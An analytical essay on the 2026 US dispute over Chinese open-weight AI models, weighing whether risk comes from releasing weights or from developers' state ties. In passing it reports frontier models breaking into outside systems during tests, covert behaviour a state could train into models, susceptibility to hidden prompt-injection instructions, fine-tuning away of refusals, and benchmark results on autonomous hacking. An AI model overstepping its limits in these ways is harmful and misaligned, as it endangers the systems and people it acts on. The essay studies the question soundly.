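# Whether the security risk of open-weight AI lies in the release or in the developer's state backing

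## Open weights and the dispute over Chinese models in 2026

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that come out of training and determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone can download them, run the model and alter it. During 2025 and 2026, Chinese companies published a series of open-weight models that came close to the best American ones, and American businesses built products on them. Officials, executives and members of Congress disagreed about whether this threatened national security and, if so, why. Some thought the danger came from publishing a powerful model, which nobody can undo. Others thought it came from the developers, and above all from their backing by an authoritarian state.

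### Open and closed models

A language model such as GPT, Claude or Kimi is a large collection of numbers. In training, a program runs vast amounts of text through the model and adjusts the numbers until the model predicts text well enough to produce it. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the dispute of 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). That fits on a consumer hard drive, but running the model takes far more chip memory than a personal computer has.

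The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Businesses send text to the developer's service over the internet, get text back and pay by the token (a word or a piece of a word). Many developers of open-weight models sell access in the same way, but their customers can also download the weights and run the model on machines they own or rent, or buy access from another company that has done so. On the day K3's weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, most at the same price as its developer, Moonshot AI.

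Who receives a user's data depends on where the model runs. A firm that uses Moonshot's service sends its text to Moonshot, but it can avoid this by running K3 in a data centre in Virginia. Semafor reported that Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argued on these grounds that the safety question concerns "who owns and operates" the server, not who made the model. That is right about the data, but how the model itself might behave is a separate question.

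Open-weight models come with less than open-source ones, and James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, complained in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that people keep confusing the two. A fully open-source model comes with its training data and code, or at least enough of them for outsiders to study how the developer made it. Few developers release that much, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Licences also vary. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Under K3's licence, companies that sell access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months.

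Anyone who has a model's weights can change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own examples, such as past conversations with customers. The new model keeps most of the old one's abilities. People publish large numbers of these derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of the new derivatives published there in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

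Fine-tuning also affects safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many run separate filters on what users send and what the model returns. The developer of a closed model controls these safeguards and can watch for suspicious use, close an account or quickly add a filter. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides which filters to keep, and can weaken its refusals through further training. The two sides of the 2026 dispute largely agree about this loss of control. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in defence of open weights, grants that weights leave the developer's control on release. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, added in his reply that nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

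In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This takes much less computing than reaching the same level from scratch. Companies across the industry do it, and both the letter's signatories and the US security agencies call the technique legitimate. The complaint against Chinese developers concerns "industrial-scale" distillation, which means collecting answers from American models covertly, in bulk and against the owners' terms. Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent this, because distillation requires only the answers. A company can distil a closed American model and then publish the weights of its own.

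### The Chinese developers and their American customers

More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish powerful models, but five come up repeatedly in the dispute. DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou. Alibaba, the technology giant, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up in which Alibaba and Tencent have invested, makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes GLM. The fifth is MiniMax, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, as did Z.ai.

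A shortage of chips is part of the reason Chinese AI developers give away their main product. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers often lack the machines to serve everyone who wants their models. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Scientific American that this "amplifying effect" makes openness more attractive to firms short of computing power, though he did not think it was the whole reason. Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions and access to the model.

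Airbnb's customer service illustrates a buyer's choice between hosted and open-weight models. If Airbnb used a hosted model such as the one behind ChatGPT to draft replies to guests, OpenAI would run the model, charge for every token and decide when to change or retire it. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company preferred Alibaba's open-weight Qwen for this job because it was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China (2025). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own customised versions on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb pays for machines and engineers, but it has no contract with Alibaba and has paid it nothing. If Alibaba changed its terms for future models, the copy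 Airbnb already has would keep working.

Low prices attract customers even when they do not run the model themselves. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, compared what developers charged in July 2026 for a million tokens of output: $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. At those rates, a company generating a billion tokens a month would pay $50,000 for Fable and $870 for DeepSeek. The real saving will often be smaller, because the models are not equally good and a firm that hosts its own copy must rent chips and find people who know how to use them, but it can still be large for routine work. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash, the food-delivery company, gives what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" to a Kimi model, and that he has praised Moonshot's quality as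 well as its cost.

American companies also publish weights, but for some time they have had little to match the Chinese models. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese developers ranked above the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers. Meinhardt and colleagues, who made that comparison, warn that developers can game such rankings, but two House committees reached much the same view of the market almost a year later, after questioning the companies that were buying models.

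How much American businesses depend on these models is hard to establish. Downloads give a rough idea. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. But one download can serve millions of customers or none, and spending figures do not capture the use of free models. Customers sometimes do not know they are using a Chinese model. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned of it only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. A company can also use many Chinese models without depending heavily on most of them. DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS, and told Congress that replacing one of them might take six months but that it could drop most of the rest almost at once.

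### From DeepSeek-R1 to the House report

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Its ability and efficiency startled investors, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more market value in one day than any company had before in the history of the US stock market. American officials considered several ways of restricting Chinese models that year. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all of them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*.

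On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. In the company's own tests, K3 generally outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but trailed Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model on general sale. Gordon wrote that analysts had not expected a Chinese model of that class until early 2027. The following week Axios reported that the administration was again weighing restrictions and might ban the most advanced Chinese models.

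In an industry letter on 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI, DoorDash and dozens of other companies urged Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models, which they said could make AI safer and cheaper. K3 had prompted the letter, but the word "China" does not appear in it, and its argument applies to open-weight models from any country. The officials weighing restrictions were targeting only Chinese companies' models.

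Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) noted that Anthropic was the most prominent company missing from the list. Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight AI, and that he most feared an authoritarian government having stronger AI than America, whether or not anyone published the weights. Moonshot released K3's weights the same day, along with a technical report and some of the software used to train it.

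Z.ai, a Chinese developer, treated publishing a model's weights as a risk in itself when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai admits in its description of the model on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability "developed faster than we expected". The weights are now public.

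On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of industrial-scale distillation of American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a joint inquiry that they had opened in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. The two Republican chairmen compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei network equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their twelve recommendations. The chairmen wanted an American open-weight programme and wanted Chinese models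 kept out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The chairmen's foreword combines two separate worries. They object that the developers "answer to Beijing", and a page later that anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model. The first objection would apply even to a Chinese model that nobody outside China had seen, while the second would apply to a published model from Texas. Both can be raised against Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, because their makers are Chinese companies and their weights are public, so the dispute over them cannot by itself settle which fact creates the danger. To settle that, one has to ask whether the danger would remain if a developer with no such ties to a state had published the same model, and whether it would remain if the same Chinese developer had kept the weights secret.

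## Three dangers and how to tell them apart

People who call Kimi K3 a security risk may mean any of three harms. Each has different victims and perpetrators, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the others.

Publication risk arises because anyone can obtain and alter a capable open-weight model, whoever made it. A criminal gang or terrorist group could download the weights, train away the refusals and run the model on its own machines, where nobody else can see the requests or cut off access. The attackers need no connection with the developer, and their victims may never have used AI.

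State-capability risk is the danger that an authoritarian government will have AI at least as strong as its rivals'. The government itself does the harm, using its armed forces and spies abroad and surveillance and censorship at home. It needs only access to a model, which it can get by building one, demanding one from a company or copying someone else's.

Supplier risk falls on people and businesses that use a model when a foreign government can influence its maker. That government could read what users send to the maker's servers, or have the maker train hidden behaviour into the model. It could also wait until customers depend on the model and then cut them off. The user is the victim here, whereas under publication risk the user is the attacker. A rule that stopped Airbnb from using Qwen might protect Airbnb's guests, but it would not hinder a ransomware gang.

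Supplier risk can also exist without publication, since the customers of a closed model in Beijing send their documents to its developer.

### Amodei's case against a ban

Dario Amodei separated two of these dangers in the post that he published on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026. He was answering reports that officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and accusations that Anthropic wanted them to. He did not number his premises, but they come to this:

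1. The gravest danger is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has, and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people.
2. Such a government can do this whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and whether or not American businesses use the model.
3. A secondary danger is that people misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions.
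4. Open weights may increase this secondary danger, because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. The country they come from makes no difference.
5. The people who would carry out such attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.
6. So a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American businesses would address neither danger.

Amodei supports premise 2 with an example. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), for drones, and to the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance. If the worst case involves no publication, publication cannot be what makes it dangerous. This is a good argument, but it proves less than his word "irrelevant" implies. It shows that a government can become dangerous without publication, but leaves open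 whether publication sometimes contributes to the danger. American companies' use of Chinese models might also contribute a little if it brought the developers money to train their next models, although Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing.

Premise 4 seems right about attackers, who have no reason to care where a useful model came from, but its origin matters to anyone trying to stop them. Congress can require American developers to test models before releasing them, but it can't require this of Moonshot, and Amodei himself writes of models "out of reach of US law". He concludes that testing to prevent misuse would have to be global and include the Chinese government, the one he fears most. He thinks this is possible because China has its own interest in preventing biological attacks.

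Premise 5 leaves a gap because it covers only people who mean harm, while premise 3 also included models with alignment problems, which a legitimate business can run. The week after Amodei's post, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during security tests, which neither company wanted. If a Chinese model did the same inside an American firm, a ban on its use would have prevented the harm. Amodei would probably reply that testing might also have prevented it, with less burden on everyone else.

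Amodei's larger omission is supplier risk, which is not one of his two fears. A ban on business use would address this danger better than the other two, since it would keep American companies from relying on developers whom Beijing can influence. Amodei writes only that bans would not address his "most serious" concerns, so he has not contradicted himself. But his post is not a complete case against a ban, because an official who worried mainly about suppliers could accept all six points and still want one.

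Instead of a ban, Amodei asks for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He comes closest to saying where the risk lies when he discusses distillation. Many of the companies that distil American models publish the weights of their own models, he writes, but this is "far less relevant" than the backing of an authoritarian state that wants to overtake the United States. He asserts that backing without arguing for it.

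### Four models compared

Kimi K3 combines publication and state ties. To separate their effects, it helps to imagine four equally capable models. A developer with ties to an authoritarian government makes two of them, and a developer without such ties makes the other two. Each developer publishes the weights of one model and keeps the other's secret.

| | Weights published | Weights kept secret |
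|---|---|---|
| Developer tied to an authoritarian state | Publication risk: yes. State-capability risk: yes. Supplier risk: yes, for everyone who runs the model, though their data need not reach the developer. | Publication risk: none, unless someone steals the weights. State-capability risk: yes. Supplier risk: only if the developer sells access, and then users' data does reach it. |
| Developer without such ties | Publication risk: yes. State-capability risk: some, if the government downloads a model better than its own. Supplier risk: none from that government. | Publication risk: none, unless someone steals the weights. State-capability risk: none, unless the government steals or distils the model. Supplier risk: none from that government. |

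These entries are illustrative. They come from reasoning about how each harm would happen, since nobody has four such models to compare. They also assume the models are equally capable, although a government's money or chips might make a developer's models better. Real ties to a state also vary in degree.

Reading across a row isolates the effect of publication, because the developer stays the same. Reading down a column isolates the effect of state ties. The two might also do something together that neither does alone, and a little notation makes this exact. For any one of the dangers, let D(p, s) be its size, where p is 1 if the weights are public and 0 if they are secret, and s is 1 if the developer has state ties and 0 if it has none. The joint effect is then

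[D(1,1) − D(0,1)] − [D(1,0) − D(0,0)]

The joint effect is the difference between the risk that publication adds when the developer has state ties and the risk it adds when the developer has none. If the two are equal, the joint effect is zero, and one can discuss publication and state ties separately.

State backing probably adds little to publication risk. A criminal gang gains about as much from a Chinese model as from an equally capable American one. Some analysts allege that Chinese developers take less care over safeguards, which would make their models more useful to the gang, but the difference would be small if safeguards are easy to remove from any published model.

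For state-capability risk, the joint effect is negative, meaning that release adds less risk when the government controls the developer. An authoritarian government gains a new capability when a developer with no ties to it publishes a strong model, but it gains little when it controls the developer, because it could have had the model anyway. Amodei's claim that openness is irrelevant therefore holds for state-controlled developers (the top row of the table) but not for developers with no ties (the bottom row).

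Unlike the other two dangers, supplier risk requires both publication and state ties when the alternative to publishing is keeping the model secret. A secret model with no outside users endangers no customers, and neither does a published model from a developer the government cannot influence. But if the developer would otherwise sell access from servers in China, publication could reduce the harm to each user while greatly increasing the number of users. Which effect is larger depends on what the users would have done without the published model.

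### Hard cases

A secret model for the Chinese military is the simplest of the hard cases because it carries only state-capability risk. No rule about publication or American customers would affect it. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, mentions a close example called Aiwu, which Chinese researchers built for the military and designed to run on both crewed and uncrewed systems.

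But the PLA also uses published commercial models. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites procurement records that show growing military adoption of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, with some units using them for intelligence work. Beihang University, which does research for the PLA, has filed patents for using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms. Remler thinks that open release speeds up adoption because any unit or contractor can download a model without asking permission. He also argues that no Chinese company could refuse a request from the party. If he is right on both points, open release saves the PLA time and paperwork, but the PLA could get the models anyway.

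When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, it adds nothing to the PLA's abilities and does not help criminals, who can download Qwen themselves. Supplier risk remains, but it is reduced because guests' messages do not pass through Alibaba. Remler denies that local hosting contains the danger. He argues that a DeepSeek model in an American data centre still gives answers that follow the Communist Party's line and is still unusually prone to obey malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. He adds that code written for a start-up may later reach a defence contractor.

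The political slant comes from Chinese rules on what models may produce, so a developer free of those rules would have no reason to train it in. The weakness against hidden instructions, however, may just be careless engineering, and any hacker could exploit it, with or without Beijing's knowledge. An American model with the same weakness would be just as dangerous to its users. The weakness is a reason to test models, but it counts against the Chinese state only if someone can show that the state wanted it there.

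When an American company builds a product on Kimi, the original supplier is harder to see. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, built a model called Tenet by further training Kimi K3, according to Webull. A law firm that buys Tenet signs a contract with an American company, but the model may retain behavior that Moonshot trained into K3 and Harvey's training didn't remove. The firm has no easy way to find out. The House chairmen described this sort of chain when they wrote that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products. A rule based only on the seller's nationality would miss Tenet, while a rule covering every descendant of a Chinese model would include it along with many harmless products.

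The case that fits Amodei's division least well began with the Llama models, which the American company Meta published for anyone to download, under terms that forbade military use. In November 2024, the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) revealed that six Chinese researchers had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights into a military tool called ChatBIT. Two of the three institutions they worked for belonged to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers meant ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence, and hoped to extend it later to strategic planning and command decisions.

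It is unclear how good ChatBIT was. The researchers had fine-tuned it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, called "a drop in the ocean". Cheung reports that it beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on scores normally used to judge translations and summaries. Those scores are weak evidence that it would be useful to an army, and Pomfret and Pang could not establish whether anyone had put it into service. Cheung also reports that researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence conglomerate, had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In one simulation, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent.

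Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it had few ways of enforcing its terms on people who already held the weights. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". Meta's better defence, quoted in Fortune (2024), was that the role of a "single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

Llama belongs in the lower left of the table, where a developer with no ties to Beijing publishes a model and the Chinese state gains capability by using it. How much this matters depends on whether the model is better than what the Chinese government already has. Meta was probably right that an old Llama made little difference. By the end of 2025 Chinese developers had passed the best American open-weight models, so a PLA laboratory had even less reason to use one. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5,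 the gain to the PLA could be large. A government worried about a rival state's capability therefore has a reason to care about open release, but chiefly of its own country's best models.

### Where others draw the line

Most participants in the 2026 dispute started with the danger that worried them most and proposed a remedy for it, rather than sorting the dangers in this way.

Remler comes closest to a full classification. He describes two "vectors" by which Chinese AI threatens the United States. The first is state instrumentalisation, in which the Communist Party uses AI directly. The second is proliferation and dependency, in which the worldwide spread of Chinese models serves the party's interests even if the party does nothing. Each vector operates in three domains, which makes six categories of risk. The domains are the kinetic (physical force and cyberattack), the cognitive (censorship,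 surveillance and influence) and the economic-technological. In the kinetic domain, for example, state instrumentalisation means better weapons and command systems for the PLA, while proliferation means that other hostile states and armed groups obtain capable models with weak safeguards.

Remler's first vector largely matches state-capability risk. His second combines publication risk with supplier risk, which weakens his main conclusion that the most significant risks are "products of the political system" that builds the models. An armed group that downloads a Chinese model could use an equally capable American one in the same way, so at least that risk comes more from publication than from party rule. Remler grants that some risks come with any capable model that lacks safeguards. But he designed the framework to cover risks that flow from party rule, so it cannot also be evidence that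 party rule is the main source of risk.

Remler improves on Amodei in one respect. Amodei fears authoritarian AI that is more powerful than America's, which makes the danger depend on who leads, while Remler wants to measure what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms. A model that can run a cyber campaign on its own threatens an American power company even if the United States has a better model. The lead may be what counts for permanent military superiority, but Remler's measure is the right one for many lesser harms.

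The White House objected to theft. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had built a platform for switching quickly between methods of access "to avoid detection". In the same statement, he said legitimate distillation played a vital role in open innovation. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened firms that engaged in such theft with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Officials had earlier considered the same listing for a different reason, the risks of open-source models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected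 the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks this is the right line and wants Washington to impose sanctions for fraud, not for the technique itself. The line is clear enough as a rule about property but incomplete as an account of danger, because theft is a fourth complaint that does not coincide with any of the three dangers. An American start-up could covertly distil Fable. A Chinese developer could also train a model honestly and hand it to the PLA, and the July principle would give no reason to object. Officials seem to have noticed that theft did not cover everything. The New York Times reported that they favoured bans on particular Chinese models on national security grounds, according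 to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models*. Another Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, said that they weighed sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected.

OpenAI's position is the least clear. A spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and get the best tools to cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the company had not explained how openness would work within such a framework. OpenAI also signed the industry letter, although Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, lists it as a later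 signer among 235 companies.

The letter's signatories were most worried about concentration. They argue that if a few closed models run everything, each becomes a single point of failure whose faults outsiders cannot detect. They admit that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace, but think publication helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei rejects this as a general rule. He argues that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against the virus would take years. The letter does not mention China, so its argument covers only the risk of publication and does not address fears about the Chinese state.

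The House chairmen started with concern about the supplier, comparing Chinese models to DJI's drones and Huawei's network equipment. But the same foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, also describes how an attacker breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. As described, the attack is an example of publication risk. It did not require the banks to have bought anything from China, so avoiding Chinese suppliers would not have protected them.

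| Who | Danger put first | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for Anthropic | An authoritarian state with stronger AI than America's | Chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, tests for all highly capable models |
| Remler | The Communist Party's use of AI, and its gains from the spread of Chinese models | Prompt government testing, public warnings, shared information among allies |
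| White House, in Axios | Theft of American technology through covert distillation | Sanctions and the Entity List, with open models left alone |
| OpenAI, in Axios | Powerful new models that nobody has evaluated | A national framework, and the best tools for cyber defenders |
| Chairmen, House Homeland Security Committee | Dependence on developers who answer to Beijing | An American open-weight alternative, and better records of which models are in use |
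| Industry letter, Microsoft | Control of AI by a few closed providers | Investment in open models, and narrow laws against misappropriation |

### The charge of commercial motive

David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, thinks much of the talk of danger is a sales strategy. In October 2025, when he was the administration's AI "czar", he accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", which here means persuading a government to adopt rules that an established company can easily meet and its rivals cannot (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge in a statement to Axios the day after Moonshot announced K3 (*Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026), and again in August, according to Fortune (*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). He also wrote, in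 a post quoted in Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

The motive is easy to see, since K3 was much cheaper than Anthropic's Fable. Amodei concedes in his post that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this "has never been my goal" and that Anthropic has never called for a ban. Despite their quarrel, he and Sacks have similar views on whether a ban would work. Sacks said that restrictions on open models would not stop Chinese labs from shipping "the next Kimi", and Amodei says that barring American customers would not address the threat from a Chinese government with powerful AI.

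Amodei's reply does not settle the charge, though, because Anthropic could gain from his own proposals too. Controls on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. In June, the company had also proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with fines based on a developer's worldwide revenue. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. That partly answers the complaint about small rivals, but it does not help a developer that wants to publish a frontier model.

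Reports of private lobbying make Amodei's denial look narrower. The Decoder, again citing the New York Times, says that Anthropic and OpenAI were both pressing officials to restrict Chinese open models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, Palazzolo and Efrati describe the two companies raising alarms about those models as part of a shared agenda. Strictly, this is compatible with what Amodei wrote, because a company could truthfully deny seeking a ban on open-weight models "as a category" while asking for limits on some of them.

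Anthropic's opponents also had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, observes that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and that companies such as Replit, which builds products on other developers' models, benefit when those models are cheap. She suggests OpenAI may have feared officials deciding which models it could sell, weeks after the government had in effect forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market.

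Every side has interests at stake, so looking at motives cannot show whether the dangers are real. Anyone can check Amodei's reasoning about a secret military model without trusting him, and that reasoning would be no weaker if he profited from it. Motives matter more when outsiders have to take a company's word, as they often must when a closed developer reports who has been distilling its models and how much they took.

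## What publishing the weights adds to the danger

Publishing the weights adds risk because the developer loses control of the model. Closing accounts, adding filters or even withdrawing the model has no effect on anyone who already has a copy.

### How the developer loses control

The weights are a file that anyone can copy, and downloaded copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original from Hugging Face. A court could order an American developer to remove the file, and a regulator in Beijing could order a Chinese developer to do the same, but neither order would erase a copy on a disk in a third country. The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for all its customers at once, but if the developer of an open-weight model publishes an improved version, attackers can keep using the old one.

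The developer also can't see what people do with the model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, downloaded the Chinese model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. Z.ai couldn't see what CAISI asked the model about hacking and biology, and it couldn't see what a criminal asked after downloading the same file.

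Publishing the weights weakens both the developer's filters and the model's trained refusals. The filters, which testers call system-level safeguards, are not released with the weights. The refusals, or model-level safeguards, are part of the weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, calls these safeguards "often easily reversible" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI therefore treats its tests of GLM-5.2's refusals as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

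This account applies regardless of the developer's country. Meta's terms did not stop Chinese military researchers from adapting Llama, and OpenAI could not switch off a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b, nor could Moonshot switch off one of K3.

Publishing the weights doesn't end all monitoring in practice, because few people can run the largest models themselves. CAISI needed data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. An attacker without such chips has to rent them or buy access from a company that hosts the model, and a host can watch for abuse and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model does. But one model may have many hosts, and the attacker needs to find only one that doesn't monitor for abuse.

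### How well open-weight models can hack

The damage people can do with an uncontrolled model depends on its abilities. Governments have published more detailed comparisons of open and closed models for hacking than for any other dangerous ability.

AISI published its first such comparison in July 2026. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest 18 need only a technical background, while the hardest 8 would normally require someone with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

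AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. From the two tests together, AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. In its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

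The narrowing is probably real, but the evidence for it comes from only two models from 2026. AISI regards the network results as the weaker evidence, partly because they come from few simulations. The results are also hard to interpret, since a model may stall either because it can't hack the next machine or because it loses track of a long task. AISI also warns that the figure doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

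Price may matter to an attacker as much as the gap in months. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of tasks that both models solved every time at $12.50 each for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could attack about 45 times as many targets with the cheaper model.

Like AISI, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6 and well below that of the best American models of the day. One of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, which covers 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit (a program that turns a flaw into an attack) it can. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches on the way to full control. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 around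 40%, and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together while its weights were still secret, and reported on 23 July in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never reached the last and most serious milestone, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In The Last Ones, a 32-step test, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. The way K3 was hosted limited the institutes to a few tests, so their overall rating of its hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone.

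K3 is well behind on these averages, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts at the same test, which is more worrying for a company with poor defences. If its true success rate were one in ten, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, and a real security team might notice the first failures. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has got it inside and directed it to attack.

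GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced three weeks later, came closer to the frontier. According to Axios, Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own test of exploit-writing, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 by Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance.

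That comparison is striking because Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off the general market. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers called the model's skill at exploits a "step-change" and one of the main reasons for giving it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. If Anthropic's count is a fair guide, anyone could download a model with nearly the same skill less than five months after AISI had recorded the jump. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a result that makes open-weight models look dangerous supports its case for mandatory testing. But the result also shows a free model almost level with one of Anthropic's best, which a company is unlikely to invent.

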